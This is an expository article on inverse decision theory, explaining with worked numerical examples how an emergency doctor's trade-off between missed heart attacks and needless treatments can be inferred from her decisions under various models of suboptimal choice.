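# Learning preferences from the choices of a suboptimal decision maker whose hypothesis class is known

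## What is observed, what is sought, and why a model of the person is needed

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from what they choose. An observer can see the choices but not the values, so the inference always depends on an assumption about how values lead to choices. The simplest assumption is that people choose as well as possible, which is often false. A less demanding one is that a person picks the best rule for their preferences from a limited set, and that the observer knows the set.

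The running example here is an emergency doctor, taken from *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), which formalizes this problem. The doctor looks at each patient's records and test results and decides whether to treat them for a heart attack. The observer sees the same information and her decisions, and knows how often patients with each pattern of findings are having a heart attack. The doctor can treat someone who is not having a heart attack (a false positive) or fail to treat someone who is (a false negative). With the same information, she can miss fewer heart attacks only by treating more people needlessly. The observer wants to learn how she trades off these two mistakes. Inferring that trade-off from yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty is called inverse decision theory (IDT).

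Asking the doctor about her preferences would require access to her. Laidlaw and Russell also note that people may judge a trade-off differently when they read a description of it than when they face it in practice.

### Four costs, one number

A decision rule is a function that maps what the doctor observes to what she decides, 1 for "treat" and 0 for "do not treat". Her preferences come in as costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. With invented numbers, in arbitrary units, the cost matrix might look like this:

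| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | C₀₀ = 0 | C₀₁ = 8 |
| Treat | C₁₀ = 4 | C₁₁ = 2 |

(Treating a real heart attack still costs 2 here, because even a successful treatment carries risks and a bill.)

That looks like four unknowns. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for the purpose of choosing a rule there is only one. The doctor's rule has no influence on who is having a heart attack. Every rule therefore starts from the same baseline, C₀₀ for each patient without a heart attack and C₁₁ for each patient with one, and a baseline that all rules share cannot affect which rule is best. The rest is the extra cost of each mistake over the correct decision: C₁₀ − C₀₀ = 4 for a needless treatment, and C₀₁ − C₁₁ = 6 for a missed heart attack. Multiplying both by the same factor does not change the ranking of rules either, so one may scale them to add up to 1. The result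 is the loss parameter

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁) = 4/10 = 0.4,

which is the cost of a false positive, with 1 − c = 0.6 as the cost of a false negative. For any rule, the expected cost under the original matrix equals a constant a times the expected cost under the reduced one, plus a constant b. Here a is the denominator above, 10, and b is the average baseline. The argument needs each mistake to cost more than the corresponding correct decision, and this also places c strictly between 0 and 1.

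The value of c expresses how bad a missed heart attack is relative to a needless treatment. At c = 0.4 a miss is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad, at c = 0.5 the two are equally bad, and at c = 0.1 a miss is nine times as bad. A doctor with a high c is therefore reluctant to treat. Because c depends only on this ratio, a doctor who considers both errors twice as bad has the same c.

### The optimal doctor's threshold

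Let q be the posterior probability of a heart attack, the probability that "treat" is the correct decision given everything observable about the case. If the doctor treats, she is wrong with probability 1 − q and pays c, an expected loss of (1 − q)c. If she does not treat, she is wrong with probability q and pays 1 − c, an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c).

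Multiplied out, this is c − qc ≤ q − qc. The term qc cancels, and what is left is q ≥ c.

So the optimal rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. Suppose c = 0.4. For a patient with q = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 from treating and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from not treating, so not treating is better. At q = 0.5 the losses are 0.20 and 0.30, so treating is better. The choice makes no difference only when q equals c, and Laidlaw and Russell show that any two optimal rules agree, with probability one, on all other cases.

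An observer can therefore infer how a doctor weighs a missed heart attack against a needless treatment, because c determines both that weighting and her threshold for treating. Suppose an optimal doctor treats a patient with q = 0.45 and does not treat one with q = 0.35. Then c is above 0.35 and no higher than 0.45, so she must consider a missed heart attack between about 1.2 and 1.9 times as bad as a needless treatment. Her decision about a third patient with q = 0.40 would narrow the range further. Her decision to treat a patient with q = 0.97 would add almost no information, since nearly any doctor would do the same, so the number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold.

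Medicine has its own version of this rule, the threshold model, and some evidence suggests that doctors behave roughly as it predicts. *How do physicians decide to treat* reports a survey in which 41 practising physicians read realistic but hypothetical cases of pulmonary embolism and acute myeloid leukaemia. Fewer of them chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. This small survey supports the direction of the predicted effect, but it does not show that the physicians' thresholds matched those that would minimise expected loss. A variant of the model based on regret also did marginally better than the expected-utility version.

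### When an error looks like a preference

Now suppose the doctor is not optimal. Her true c is 0.4, but she consistently takes the odds of a heart attack to be half of what they are. She wants to treat when the odds reach 2 to 3 (the odds form of 0.4). Because she halves them, she treats only when the true odds reach 4 to 3, at q ≈ 0.57. An observer who assumes she is optimal will conclude that c ≈ 0.57, and so that she regards a missed heart attack as only three quarters as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually regards it as one and a half times as bad. More data will not help, because her decisions are exactly those of an optimal doctor with c ≈ 0.57.

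Other errors are easier to notice. Suppose a doctor, again with c = 0.4, relies on blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. One patient has an alarming ECG but unremarkable blood pressure and heart rate. Given all the information, q is 0.9, but the doctor does not treat. Another patient has the reverse pattern, with q = 0.2, and the doctor treats. No optimal doctor could have made both decisions, because the first would require c above 0.9 and the second c of at most 0.2. The observer can therefore tell that the doctor is not choosing optimally, but not yet what she prefers.

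Real emergency doctors seem to err in something like this second way. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied the decision to test for a heart attack, one step before treatment, in 246,265 emergency visits at a large hospital. In their model, a physician tests when her own estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold, and payment for each test lowers that threshold. If her estimates were accurate, the payment could lead to too many tests, but it could not lead her to test some patients too much while testing others too little. They found both over-testing and under-testing. They calculate that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, while many high-risk patients went untested and later suffered serious cardiac events at rates well above the level at which clinical guidelines call for testing. They also found that the risk model that best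 predicts whom physicians test is much simpler than the one that best predicts the test results. They describe this evidence as suggestive, but a doctor who works from too simple a picture of risk is similar to one who chooses from a limited set of rules.

Their study also illustrates how the observer's q can be wrong even when the doctor's is right, because the doctor may see things that the records leave out. Among patients with ECG data, adding the ECG to the algorithm lowered the predicted risk for 97.5%. Partly for this reason, Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not treat every departure from the algorithm as a mistake, and checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

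*Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* makes a similar distinction between judgement and preference. It uses signal detection theory, which treats separately how well a physician can tell severe injuries from minor ones (perceptual sensitivity) and how severe an injury must seem before she transfers the patient (the decisional threshold). Either low sensitivity or a high threshold could explain why she did not transfer a badly injured patient.

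To separate a person's preferences from their errors using decisions alone, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumed link from preferences to choices that can be inverted to infer preferences. People seem to do this with each other. In *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) give the example of a friend who goes to see a comedy. What this suggests about whether he likes comedies in general depends on what else was playing. They compared two accounts of how people draw such conclusions. In one, people invert a model of how preferences lead to decisions; in the other, they infer preferences directly from features of the decision, such as the number of films turned down. The data favoured inversion, but this does not show whether the model people invert is correct. An observer who assumes nothing about how a person errs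 cannot, in general, recover the person's preferences from any amount of behaviour.

### Three assumptions about the doctor

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the person picks the decision rule with the lowest expected loss from a hypothesis class, the set of rules that the person is able or willing to consider. This set may leave out the rule that is best overall. They analyse three settings.

If the doctor is *optimal*, the class contains every possible rule, and the threshold on q gives her preference directly.

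If she is *suboptimal with a known class*, the observer knows which rules she chooses from, for instance those that use only blood pressure and heart rate. This knowledge is enough to correct the inference in the ECG example. Suppose that, based on blood pressure and heart rate alone, the probability of a heart attack is 0.25 for the patient she left untreated and 0.6 for the one she treated. Her decisions are then consistent with each other, and they imply that c is between 0.25 and 0.6, a range that includes the true value of 0.4. The general method replaces q with a quantity computed from the class, and the rest of the inference is almost unchanged.

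If she is *suboptimal with an unknown class*, the observer has only a list of candidate classes. She might use blood pressure and heart rate, or those and the ECG, or she might give some findings too much weight. To work out c, the observer may also have to work out which class she is using, and this can require observing considerably more decisions.

All three settings share strong assumptions. The observer knows the joint distribution of cases and correct decisions, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rarely true in practice, though one can estimate it from data. The doctor minimises expected loss, but behavioural economists have documented people who weigh risks in other ways. The restriction to two options matters less, because a choice among many options reduces to choices between pairs if the choice between any two does not depend on which others are available.

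### Why not just copy the doctor?

An observer who only wanted to predict what this doctor will do next week with similar patients could fit a model to her decisions and ignore c. But a system that copies her decisions also copies her mistakes, so if she ignores the ECG, the system will too. If the hospital instead learns that her c is 0.4, it can compute q from all the available data and treat whenever q is at least 0.4, which serves her own preferences better than she does. Laidlaw and Russell give this reason for estimating c and two others. Knowing c helps to predict behaviour when circumstances change. At a hospital with much older patients, the same symptoms may imply a different probability of a heart attack, and a copied rule from symptoms to decisions would still reflect the old probabilities. Sometimes c is also of interest in itself, since guidelines exist for trading off different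 treatment errors and one may want to know whether doctors follow them.

### Origins and neighbouring problems

IDT began in cervical cancer screening, as a way to deal with the difficulty of quantifying medical losses. The standard of care was a Pap smear, followed by a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification) if the smear was positive, a biopsy if the colposcopy was positive, and treatment if the biopsy was positive. *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, a conference abstract (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004), assumed that this sequence was optimal and inferred the costs that would make it so. It found, for example, that skipping the biopsy would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the incremental cost of a biopsy. Anyone who thinks the biopsy is worthwhile must therefore consider the loss to be at least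 that large.

This early work estimates a region of possible losses rather than a single number. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) estimated such a region and found evidence in favour of the standard of care. A year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the same five researchers concluded that the standard of care was probably not optimal, and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive smear would be better. They also distinguished two uses of the method, which are to learn the losses behind an optimal practice and to check whether the losses that would justify a suboptimal one are reasonable. The second use does not recover the preferences of the people who follow the practice. Laidlaw and Russell supplied the analysis needed to recover them, which covers suboptimal decision makers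 and how many decisions the observer must see.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the corresponding problem for sequences of actions. The task is to infer a person's reward function, the score for situations and actions that they are trying to maximise, from how they act over time. IDT is a special case with two hidden states (heart attack or none), two actions, and decisions that don't affect the next patient. Nearly all IRL methods assume that the person is optimal, or optimal apart from random noise.

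Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models, particularly language models. People judge a model's outputs, usually by picking the better of two. Developers fit a reward function to those judgements, then train the model to score well on it. Fitting the reward function requires an assumption about how people's comparisons depend on what they value. If that assumption is wrong, the reward function can be wrong too, as the estimate of c was for the doctor who halved the odds.

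## Choosing a model of how the person falls short

A behavioural model must be able to describe the mistakes the person makes, and it must leave her preference identifiable, meaning that unlimited observations of her decisions would determine c. These requirements conflict, because a model that permits every possible mistake fits any doctor's decisions at every value of c.

### A restricted hypothesis class

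Laidlaw and Russell give two main examples of a hypothesis class H. The first contains every rule that uses only certain features, which fits the doctor who ignores the ECG. In the second, the doctor weights the features by w, adds them up, and treats when the total reaches a cut-off b. Her weights may be wrong (a weight of zero means she ignores the feature), but she chooses the best b for her value of c.

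Suppose she gives heart rate and the ECG equal weight, although the ECG is far more informative. As long as a higher total means a higher probability of a heart attack, her best cut-off is the total at which the proportion of patients having a heart attack reaches c. An observer who knows her weights can calculate that proportion for each total and infer c from where she starts to treat. Although her mistakes are systematic, c is still identifiable if enough cases fall near her threshold and the class meets a technical condition explained in the next section.

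The model assumes that the doctor is good at setting cut-offs, even if she is bad at using evidence. But the doctor who halves the odds of a heart attack ranks patients perfectly and sets the cut-off in the wrong place. If her class contains every cut-off on q, it contains the optimal rule, and the model implies that she would have chosen it. The observer would again conclude that her c is 0.57, when it is actually 0.4.

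The model is also deterministic, so a doctor who follows one rule makes the same decision whenever she sees the same findings. If she slips even once, there may be no value of c that fits all her decisions.

A further assumption is that the class stays the same whatever is at stake. A doctor might skip the ECG because reading it takes time, but read it carefully when a mistake would be more serious. Economists call this rational inattention, in which people choose how much information to gather by weighing its cost against the better decisions it allows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a test for it. The analyst knows the truth in each case and what the person decided, but not what the person observed. The person must act in at least two environments with different rewards but the same cost of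 information. The decisions are consistent with rational inattention exactly when a certain set of linear inequalities has a solution. The test requires much less knowledge of what the doctor looks at, but it yields a set of possible preferences rather than a single answer, even though it assumes unlimited observations.

### Nearly optimal decisions

The observer may want to assume only that the doctor's mistakes are small, without specifying what kind she makes. This means assuming that the expected loss of her rule exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most some small amount Δ. Laidlaw and Russell show that c can be impossible to identify under this assumption.

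To illustrate their construction with numbers, let Δ be 0.05. Suppose 98% of patients are clear cases, half with q = 0 and half with q = 1. The other 2% are spread evenly between q = 0.3 and q = 0.7. The doctor treats whenever q is at least 0.4.

If her c is 0.4, this rule is optimal. If her c is 0.6, she should treat only patients with q of at least 0.6, so she is wrong about those between 0.4 and 0.6. But they make up only 1% of patients, and treating one of them leads to an average loss 0.1 higher than not treating. Her excess loss is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, far below Δ, so she also counts as nearly optimal with c = 0.6. Her decisions are identical in both cases, so however many we observe, we can't tell whether she considers a missed heart attack one and a half times as bad as a needless treatment or only two thirds as bad.

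The general result (the paper's Lemma C.1) holds for any Δ above 0 and up to 1, and any error ε below 1/4. For every method of estimating c, there is a decision problem and a nearly optimal doctor for which the estimate is off by at least ε with probability at least one half, whatever the sample size. An observer could learn an optimal doctor's c from the same patients, so the choice of patients doesn't cause this error.

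Near-optimality can still be useful despite the lemma. Suppose instead that q is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A cut-off that is off by d then affects a proportion d of patients, at an average extra loss of d/2 each, so the excess loss is d²/2. If the observer knows that this loss is at most 0.001, then d is at most about 0.045. A doctor who treats patients with q of 0.4 or more must then have a c between roughly 0.355 and 0.445. That range may be precise enough for some purposes, but more data will not narrow it, and the observer still needs a source for Δ.

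### Minimising a substitute for the true loss

The true loss is hard to minimise because it jumps when a decision flips from "do not treat" to "treat". Machine learning instead minimises a smoother function, called a surrogate loss, and a person might do something similar. Suppose the doctor gives each patient a score f and treats when f is at least 0. Her surrogate loss is c × V(f) for a patient without a heart attack and (1 − c) × V(−f) for a patient with one, where V is a function that penalises scores on the wrong side of zero.

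Laidlaw and Russell prove that if she can use any scoring function at all, this makes no difference to her decisions, provided that V is convex and strictly increasing around zero. Consider a patient with q above c. The expected surrogate loss is

(1 − q)c × V(f) + q(1 − c) × V(−f).

Because q is above c, the weight on V(−f) is larger than the weight on V(f), so raising the score slightly from f = 0 lowers the loss. The loss is convex, so the best score cannot be negative, and the doctor treats. The argument reverses when q is below c. For the logistic loss, the best score is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of c, which is positive exactly when q exceeds c. The hinge and squared losses also meet the conditions.

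In the main text of their paper, Laidlaw and Russell state without qualification that reasonable surrogates are no different from the true loss. In the appendix, they limit this result to optimal decision makers and to problems without uncertainty, and note that a suboptimal decision maker who faces uncertainty may end up with a different rule. The difference can be large, as a small invented example shows.

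Suppose the doctor relies on one blood test, and considers both errors equally bad (c = 0.5):

| Test value | Share of patients | Probability of heart attack | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.8 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The doctor only considers scores that are a straight-line function of the test value, and she fits the line by least squares, with heart attacks coded as 1 and other cases as −1. The extreme values at 10 flatten the line, so patients with a value of 1 get a negative score and no treatment. A different line, positive at 1 and negative at 0, would give a rule with a lower true loss. An observer who knows that she uses cut-offs on this test, and assumes that she picked the best one, will place c between 0.8 and 0.9. To use a known hypothesis class, the observer therefore needs to know which loss the doctor minimises as well as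 which rules the class contains.

### Distorted probabilities

All the models so far assume that the doctor is trying to minimise an expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell leave open what happens to IDT when people instead follow prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices in practice.

One part of prospect theory is easy to add. People seem to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for this is the Prelec function, which *Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs* (2019) uses to model biased beliefs:

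w(p) = exp(−k(−log p)^α),

where k and α are positive. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, always increases with p, and has the pattern just described when α is below 1.

Suppose the doctor takes w(q) as the probability of a heart attack and 1 − w(q) as the probability that there is none. She treats when w(q) is at least c. Let c be 0.1, so that a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and let k = 1 and α = 0.65. She starts to treat at q ≈ 0.027, because w(0.027) ≈ 0.1. An observer who assumes she is optimal concludes that she considers a missed heart attack about 36 times as bad as a needless treatment.

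As with the doctor who halves the odds, her decisions look exactly like those of an optimal doctor with a different c, because w(q) always rises with q. The observer can correct for the distortion if they know w, since c is then w evaluated at her threshold. Yes-or-no decisions of this kind cannot reveal both w and c. (Prospect theory has other parts, such as treating losses differently from gains, which this calculation leaves out.)

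### Random slips: the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model is the most common way to allow for mistakes in preference learning. The person chooses better options more often, but not always. For the doctor, the expected loss from not treating minus the expected loss from treating is

q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c = q − c,

so treating is better by q − c. In the Boltzmann model, each option's probability is proportional to exp(−β × expected loss), which gives

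P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c))).

The parameter β states how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she flips a coin for every patient, and as β grows she approaches the optimal rule. With c = 0.4 and β = 10, she treats 27% of patients with q = 0.3, 73% of those with q = 0.5 and 99% of those with q = 0.9. Her slips are most frequent when the choice matters least. (The value of β also depends on the units of loss. If both kinds of mistake become twice as costly, c stays the same but β doubles, so β reflects the stakes as well as her care.)

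Both c and β are identifiable here as long as β is not zero. The log-odds of treatment are βq − βc, which is a straight line in q, so an observer who knows how often she treats at two different values of q can solve for both.

A Boltzmann doctor's c can be identified even when there is no uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this is impossible for an optimal doctor, since every optimal doctor treats all patients with q = 1 and none with q = 0. But a Boltzmann doctor with c = 0.4 and β = 10 treats 1.8% of the patients who are certainly healthy and misses 0.25% of the certain heart attacks. The log-odds of treatment are −4 and 6, which gives c = 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. This inference probably shouldn't be trusted, because it depends entirely on the exact shape of the formula in the cases where slips are rarest. Laidlaw and Russell also find it implausible that an emergency doctor would randomly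 fail to treat a patient who is clearly having a heart attack.

Systematic error is the bigger problem. Suppose the doctor who ignores the ECG sees equal numbers of two kinds of patient: those with q = 0.9, whom she never treats, and those with q = 0.2, whom she always treats. The Boltzmann model that best fits these decisions has β = 0, even though she is perfectly consistent in how she uses the features she looks at. Under that model she chooses at random, so every value of c fits equally well.

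### Suboptimal experts as experts with uncertain preferences

Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, give a more general model of experts who do not always decide the same way. They require only that the probability of treatment never falls as q rises. They prove that any such doctor behaves as if she drew a new threshold T at random for each patient and treated when q was at least T.

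This holds because the doctor treats nobody at q = 0 and everybody at q = 1, and the probability that she treats never decreases in between. As a function of q, this probability is therefore the cumulative distribution function of a random variable T. The distribution of T is unique because that function determines it.

They apply this to three kinds of expert:

- An expert who decides optimally but flips a constant share of her decisions, say a quarter. Her threshold is 0 with probability 1/4, c with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4.
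- A group of experts with different thresholds, where each case goes to a random member. T then has the same distribution as the thresholds in the group.
- An expert who lacks some of the information, or has extra information. If she is roughly optimal given what she sees, she should treat more often as q rises.

A Boltzmann doctor almost fits this description too, as her thresholds would follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on c. But she sometimes errs at q = 0 and q = 1, which the proof rules out, so a few of her thresholds would have to lie below 0 or above 1. The expert with constant flips has the same problem at the endpoints.

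This may be of limited use for systematic error. The ECG example may not meet the condition. If every patient with q = 0.2 is like the one she treated and every patient with q = 0.9 is like the one she did not, the probability of treatment falls from 1 to 0 as q rises. The condition could well hold in a population with many kinds of patient at each value of q. Even then, the distribution of T only describes her behaviour. To infer her preference from it, the observer needs to know which point of the distribution corresponds to c. For an expert who flips fewer than half of her decisions at random, that point is the median. For other suboptimal experts, Robertson and colleagues assume that the expert can steer the algorithm towards the right threshold.

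The experiments, which used simulated decision makers and no human subjects, are mildly encouraging. Each decision maker judged cases from a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, using only a random subset of the features, while an algorithm chose which cases to show. After 30 decisions, the estimated threshold was off by 0.046 on average when the decision makers used 15 features, and by 0.047 when they used all 30. Losing half of the features hardly affected the error, though this may only mean that the features overlap.

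### Slips within a restricted class

Real doctors probably make both systematic mistakes and random ones, so it is natural to combine the restricted class with the Boltzmann model. Neither Laidlaw and Russell nor Robertson and colleagues write down this combination, but it takes only one substitution. The induced posterior probability q_H is the value of c at which the best rule in the class switches its decision on a given case, and it plays the part that q plays for an optimal doctor. Putting it into the Boltzmann formula gives

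P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q_H − c))).

When the doctor ignores certain features, this substitution follows directly from the Boltzmann model, because q_H is the probability of a heart attack given the features she uses, and so q_H − c is the difference in expected loss as she sees it. For other hypothesis classes, the substitution is an extra assumption, because q_H may not be a probability she has in mind.

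The patient she left untreated had q = 0.9 but q_H = 0.25, and the one she treated had q = 0.2 but q_H = 0.6. With c = 0.4 and β = 10, the ordinary Boltzmann model gives this pair of decisions a probability of about 0.0008, while the combined model gives it 0.72.

As before, c and β are both identifiable if q_H takes at least two values and β is not zero. An occasional slip can no longer rule out every value of c, but the observer must now be right about the form of the noise as well as about the class. Estimating c from the value of q_H at which she treats half of the patients is safer than relying on how often she slips in clear cases, because that value equals c for any noise that favours the better option.

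The table compares the models. In all of them except rational inattention, the observer must also know the probability of a heart attack given the findings.

| Model | Kind of error | Is c identifiable? | What the observer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted class | Ignored or wrongly weighted features | Yes, with enough cases near the threshold | The class |
| Rational inattention | Too little information gathered | Only a set of possible preferences | The truth in each case, in two or more environments |
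| Nearly optimal | Any, if the excess loss is small | Not in general; at best a range | The bound Δ |
| Surrogate loss | None if all rules are available; otherwise a poor choice within the class | Yes if all rules are available; otherwise there is no guarantee | Whether the class is restricted, and if so the class and the surrogate |
| Distorted probabilities | Threshold in the wrong place | Only if the distortion is known | The function w |
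| Boltzmann | Random slips | Yes, if β is not zero | That she uses all the evidence correctly |
| Random threshold | Slips, disagreement within a group, some missing information | Only with a link between c and the thresholds | Which point of the distribution is c |
| Boltzmann with q_H | Systematic errors and random slips | Yes, if β is not zero and q_H varies | The class and the form of the noise |

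## Computing the preference when the hypothesis class is known

Suppose the observer knows the class, and the doctor always follows the best rule in it for her c. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can then treat her almost like an optimal doctor, with q_H in place of q. The computation has four steps:

1. For each value of c between 0 and 1, find the rule in the class with the lowest expected loss.
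2. Check that these rules are monotone, meaning that raising c only ever turns "treat" into "do not treat".
3. For each kind of patient, find the value of c at which the decision switches. This value is q_H.
4. Choose a c that separates the patients she treated from those she did not.

Only the last step uses her decisions. The first three depend on the class and the patient population, so the observer can complete them before seeing her treat anyone.

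### A doctor who ignores a test

In this invented example, each patient has one of four equally common symptom levels, and a test is positive for half of the patients at each level. The doctor looks at the symptoms and ignores the test, and her c is 0.4.

| Symptom level | q if the test is negative | q if the test is positive | q_H | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Do not treat |
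| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Do not treat |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Treat |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Treat |

Her class contains 16 rules, because she can treat or not treat at each of the four levels. The expected loss of a rule is c times the share of patients she would treat needlessly under it, plus 1 − c times the share whose heart attacks she would miss. For example, if she treats only patients at levels 3 and 4, she treats 20% of all patients needlessly and misses heart attacks in 10%, so the loss is 0.2c + 0.1(1 − c).

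Each rule's loss is therefore a straight line when plotted against c, and the best rule at any c is the one whose line is lowest there. Only five of the 16 are ever the lowest:

| Levels treated | Needless treatments | Missed heart attacks | Best when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 0% | below 0.10 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 37.5% | 2.5% | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 3, 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 22.5% | 0.50 to 0.70 |
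| None | 0% | 40% | above 0.70 |

These rules are monotone. As c rises, levels drop out of treatment and never return. They drop out at the four values of q_H: level 1 at c = 0.10, level 2 at 0.30, level 3 at 0.50 and level 4 at 0.70.

The doctor treats levels 3 and 4. Her c is at most 0.50 because she treats level 3, and above 0.30 because she does not treat level 2. The observer concludes that c is in the range (0.30, 0.50], which contains the true value. More patients of these kinds would not narrow the range, because she would make the same decisions at any c within it. To narrow it, the observer needs patients whose q_H is between 0.30 and 0.50.

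(An optimal doctor with the same c would tell the observer slightly less. She would treat at q = 0.50 and not at q = 0.20, which places c in (0.20, 0.50]. This is an accident of the numbers chosen here, but it does show that a suboptimal doctor can be as informative as an optimal one.)

### Why each patient has one switching point

The method works only if each patient's decision switches once as c varies. Laidlaw and Russell call the rules that are best for at least one value of c the *optimal subset* of the class. The subset is monotone if, for any two rules in it, one treats everyone the other treats, and possibly more. Their Lemma 4.5 states that if the subset is monotone, every patient has a single switching point q_H.

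The proof needs one preliminary fact, that a higher c never leads to more treatment overall. Let S be the share of patients treated under a rule, T the share who are treated and really are having a heart attack, and π the share of all patients who are having one. Needless treatments are then S − T and missed heart attacks are π − T, so the expected loss is

c(S − T) + (1 − c)(π − T) = cS − T + (1 − c)π.

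The last term is the same for every rule and can be dropped. Now take a rule that is best at c, with shares S and T, and a rule that is best at some higher value c′, with shares S′ and T′. Each does at least as well as the other at its own value:

cS − T ≤ cS′ − T′

c′S′ − T′ ≤ c′S − T

Adding the two lines cancels T and T′ and leaves, after rearranging, (c′ − c)(S′ − S) ≤ 0. Since c′ is larger than c, S′ cannot be larger than S. This corresponds to Lemma A.1 in Laidlaw and Russell's appendix. They state it with strict inequalities, but their proof supports only weak ones. Weak ones are enough for the argument when each kind of patient makes up some share of the population.

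Suppose a patient's decision switched the wrong way, so that the best rule at c leaves the patient untreated and the best rule at c′ treats the patient. Because the optimal subset is monotone, one of these rules must treat everybody the other treats. That must be the rule for c′, since only it treats this patient. It therefore treats more patients in total, which the preliminary fact rules out. So as c rises, each patient's decision can only go from "treat" to "do not treat". There is no gap between the values of c where the patient is treated and those where the patient is not, because the best rule gives one decision or the other at every c.

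By Corollary 4.6, the doctor treats when q_H is above c and does not treat when it is below. If q_H equals c, both decisions are consistent with an optimal choice from the class. An optimal doctor is the special case in which the class contains every possible rule, so q_H equals q.

### Finding q_H without listing rules

Listing every rule soon becomes impractical, since 20 symptom patterns instead of four levels would give more than a million rules. If the doctor ignores certain features, there is no need to list them, because q_H is the probability of a heart attack given the features she does use. She has to make the same decision for everyone at a given symptom level, so she treats when the average risk at that level is at least c. At level 3, half of the patients have q = 0.20 and half have q = 0.80, so q_H = 0.50. An observer can compute q_H without the test results, from the proportion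 of patients at each symptom level who turn out to be having a heart attack.

The observer must average over the population for which the doctor's rule is the best in her class. Suppose she formed her habits in the population above, then moved to a hospital where 80% of tests are positive at every level. The average risks there are 0.13, 0.42, 0.68 and 0.82, so the best rule in her class would also treat level 2. If she keeps treating only levels 3 and 4 out of habit, an observer who uses the new hospital's averages will place c in (0.42, 0.68], which excludes the true value of 0.4. Laidlaw and Russell's result assumes that her rule is the best one for the same distribution of patients that the observer uses to calculate q_H.

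In the second common class, the doctor adds up findings with fixed weights and chooses only the cut-off. Her rules are always monotone, since a higher cut-off can only remove patients from treatment. If the risk rises with the total, q_H is the risk at each total. If it doesn't, q_H has to be averaged over some of the totals. Take three equally common totals, 1, 2 and 3, with risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. She can't treat patients with a total of 2 without also treating those with a total of 3. Treating only those with a total of 3 is never her best option, because adding the patients with a total of 2 is better when c is below 0.6, and treating nobody is better when c is above 0.4. So she treats both groups when c is below their average risk of 0.5 and neither when it is above, and q_H is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the three totals. Neither group has a risk of 0.5, so q_H need not be a probability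 that the doctor, or anyone else, would assign to the patient.

If she minimises a surrogate loss, step 1 has to use that loss, and the rules it produces may not be monotone.

### Reading the same decisions with the wrong model

An observer who assumes that the first doctor uses the test compares her decisions with q instead of q_H. The doctor treats level 3 patients with a negative test, whose q is 0.20, so c would have to be at most 0.20. She does not treat level 2 patients with a positive test, whose q is 0.50, so c would also have to be above 0.50, and no threshold meets both conditions.

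The observer might choose the threshold c that leaves the fewest decisions unexplained. Of the eight combinations of symptom level and test result, a c in (0.15, 0.20] mispredicts her decision for only one (level 2 with a positive test), and every other threshold mispredicts at least two. That might look like a good fit, but the observer would conclude that she considers a missed heart attack between 4 and about 5.7 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true figure is 1.5.

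The Boltzmann model does better here. Fitted to q, with equal numbers of patients in all eight groups, it gives c ≈ 0.37 and β ≈ 6.1, and this c is in the correct range. But the fitted model predicts that the doctor treats 26% of level 3 patients with a negative test, when she treats all of them, and 69% of level 2 patients with a positive test, when she treats none of them.

The accurate estimate is also partly due to luck. A doctor with c = 0.6 who ignores the same test treats only level 4. The known-class method places her c in (0.50, 0.70], but the Boltzmann fit gives about 0.72, which is too high for any doctor in this class who treats level 4. A c of 0.72 would mean that she considers a missed heart attack only 0.4 times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually considers it two thirds as bad.

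### What the hospital gains from knowing c

If the hospital uses the first doctor's c together with all the evidence, it treats everyone with q of at least 0.4, which means level 2 and level 3 patients with a positive test and all level 4 patients. The table compares the losses, at the doctor's true c, from three ways of treating 800 patients, 100 from each of the eight groups.

| Rule | Needless treatments | Missed heart attacks | Expected loss per patient |
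|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own | 160 | 80 | 0.14 |
| Best rule for c = 0.4 | 130 | 50 | 0.1025 |
| Best rule for the misread c, (0.15, 0.20] | 210 | 30 | 0.1275 |

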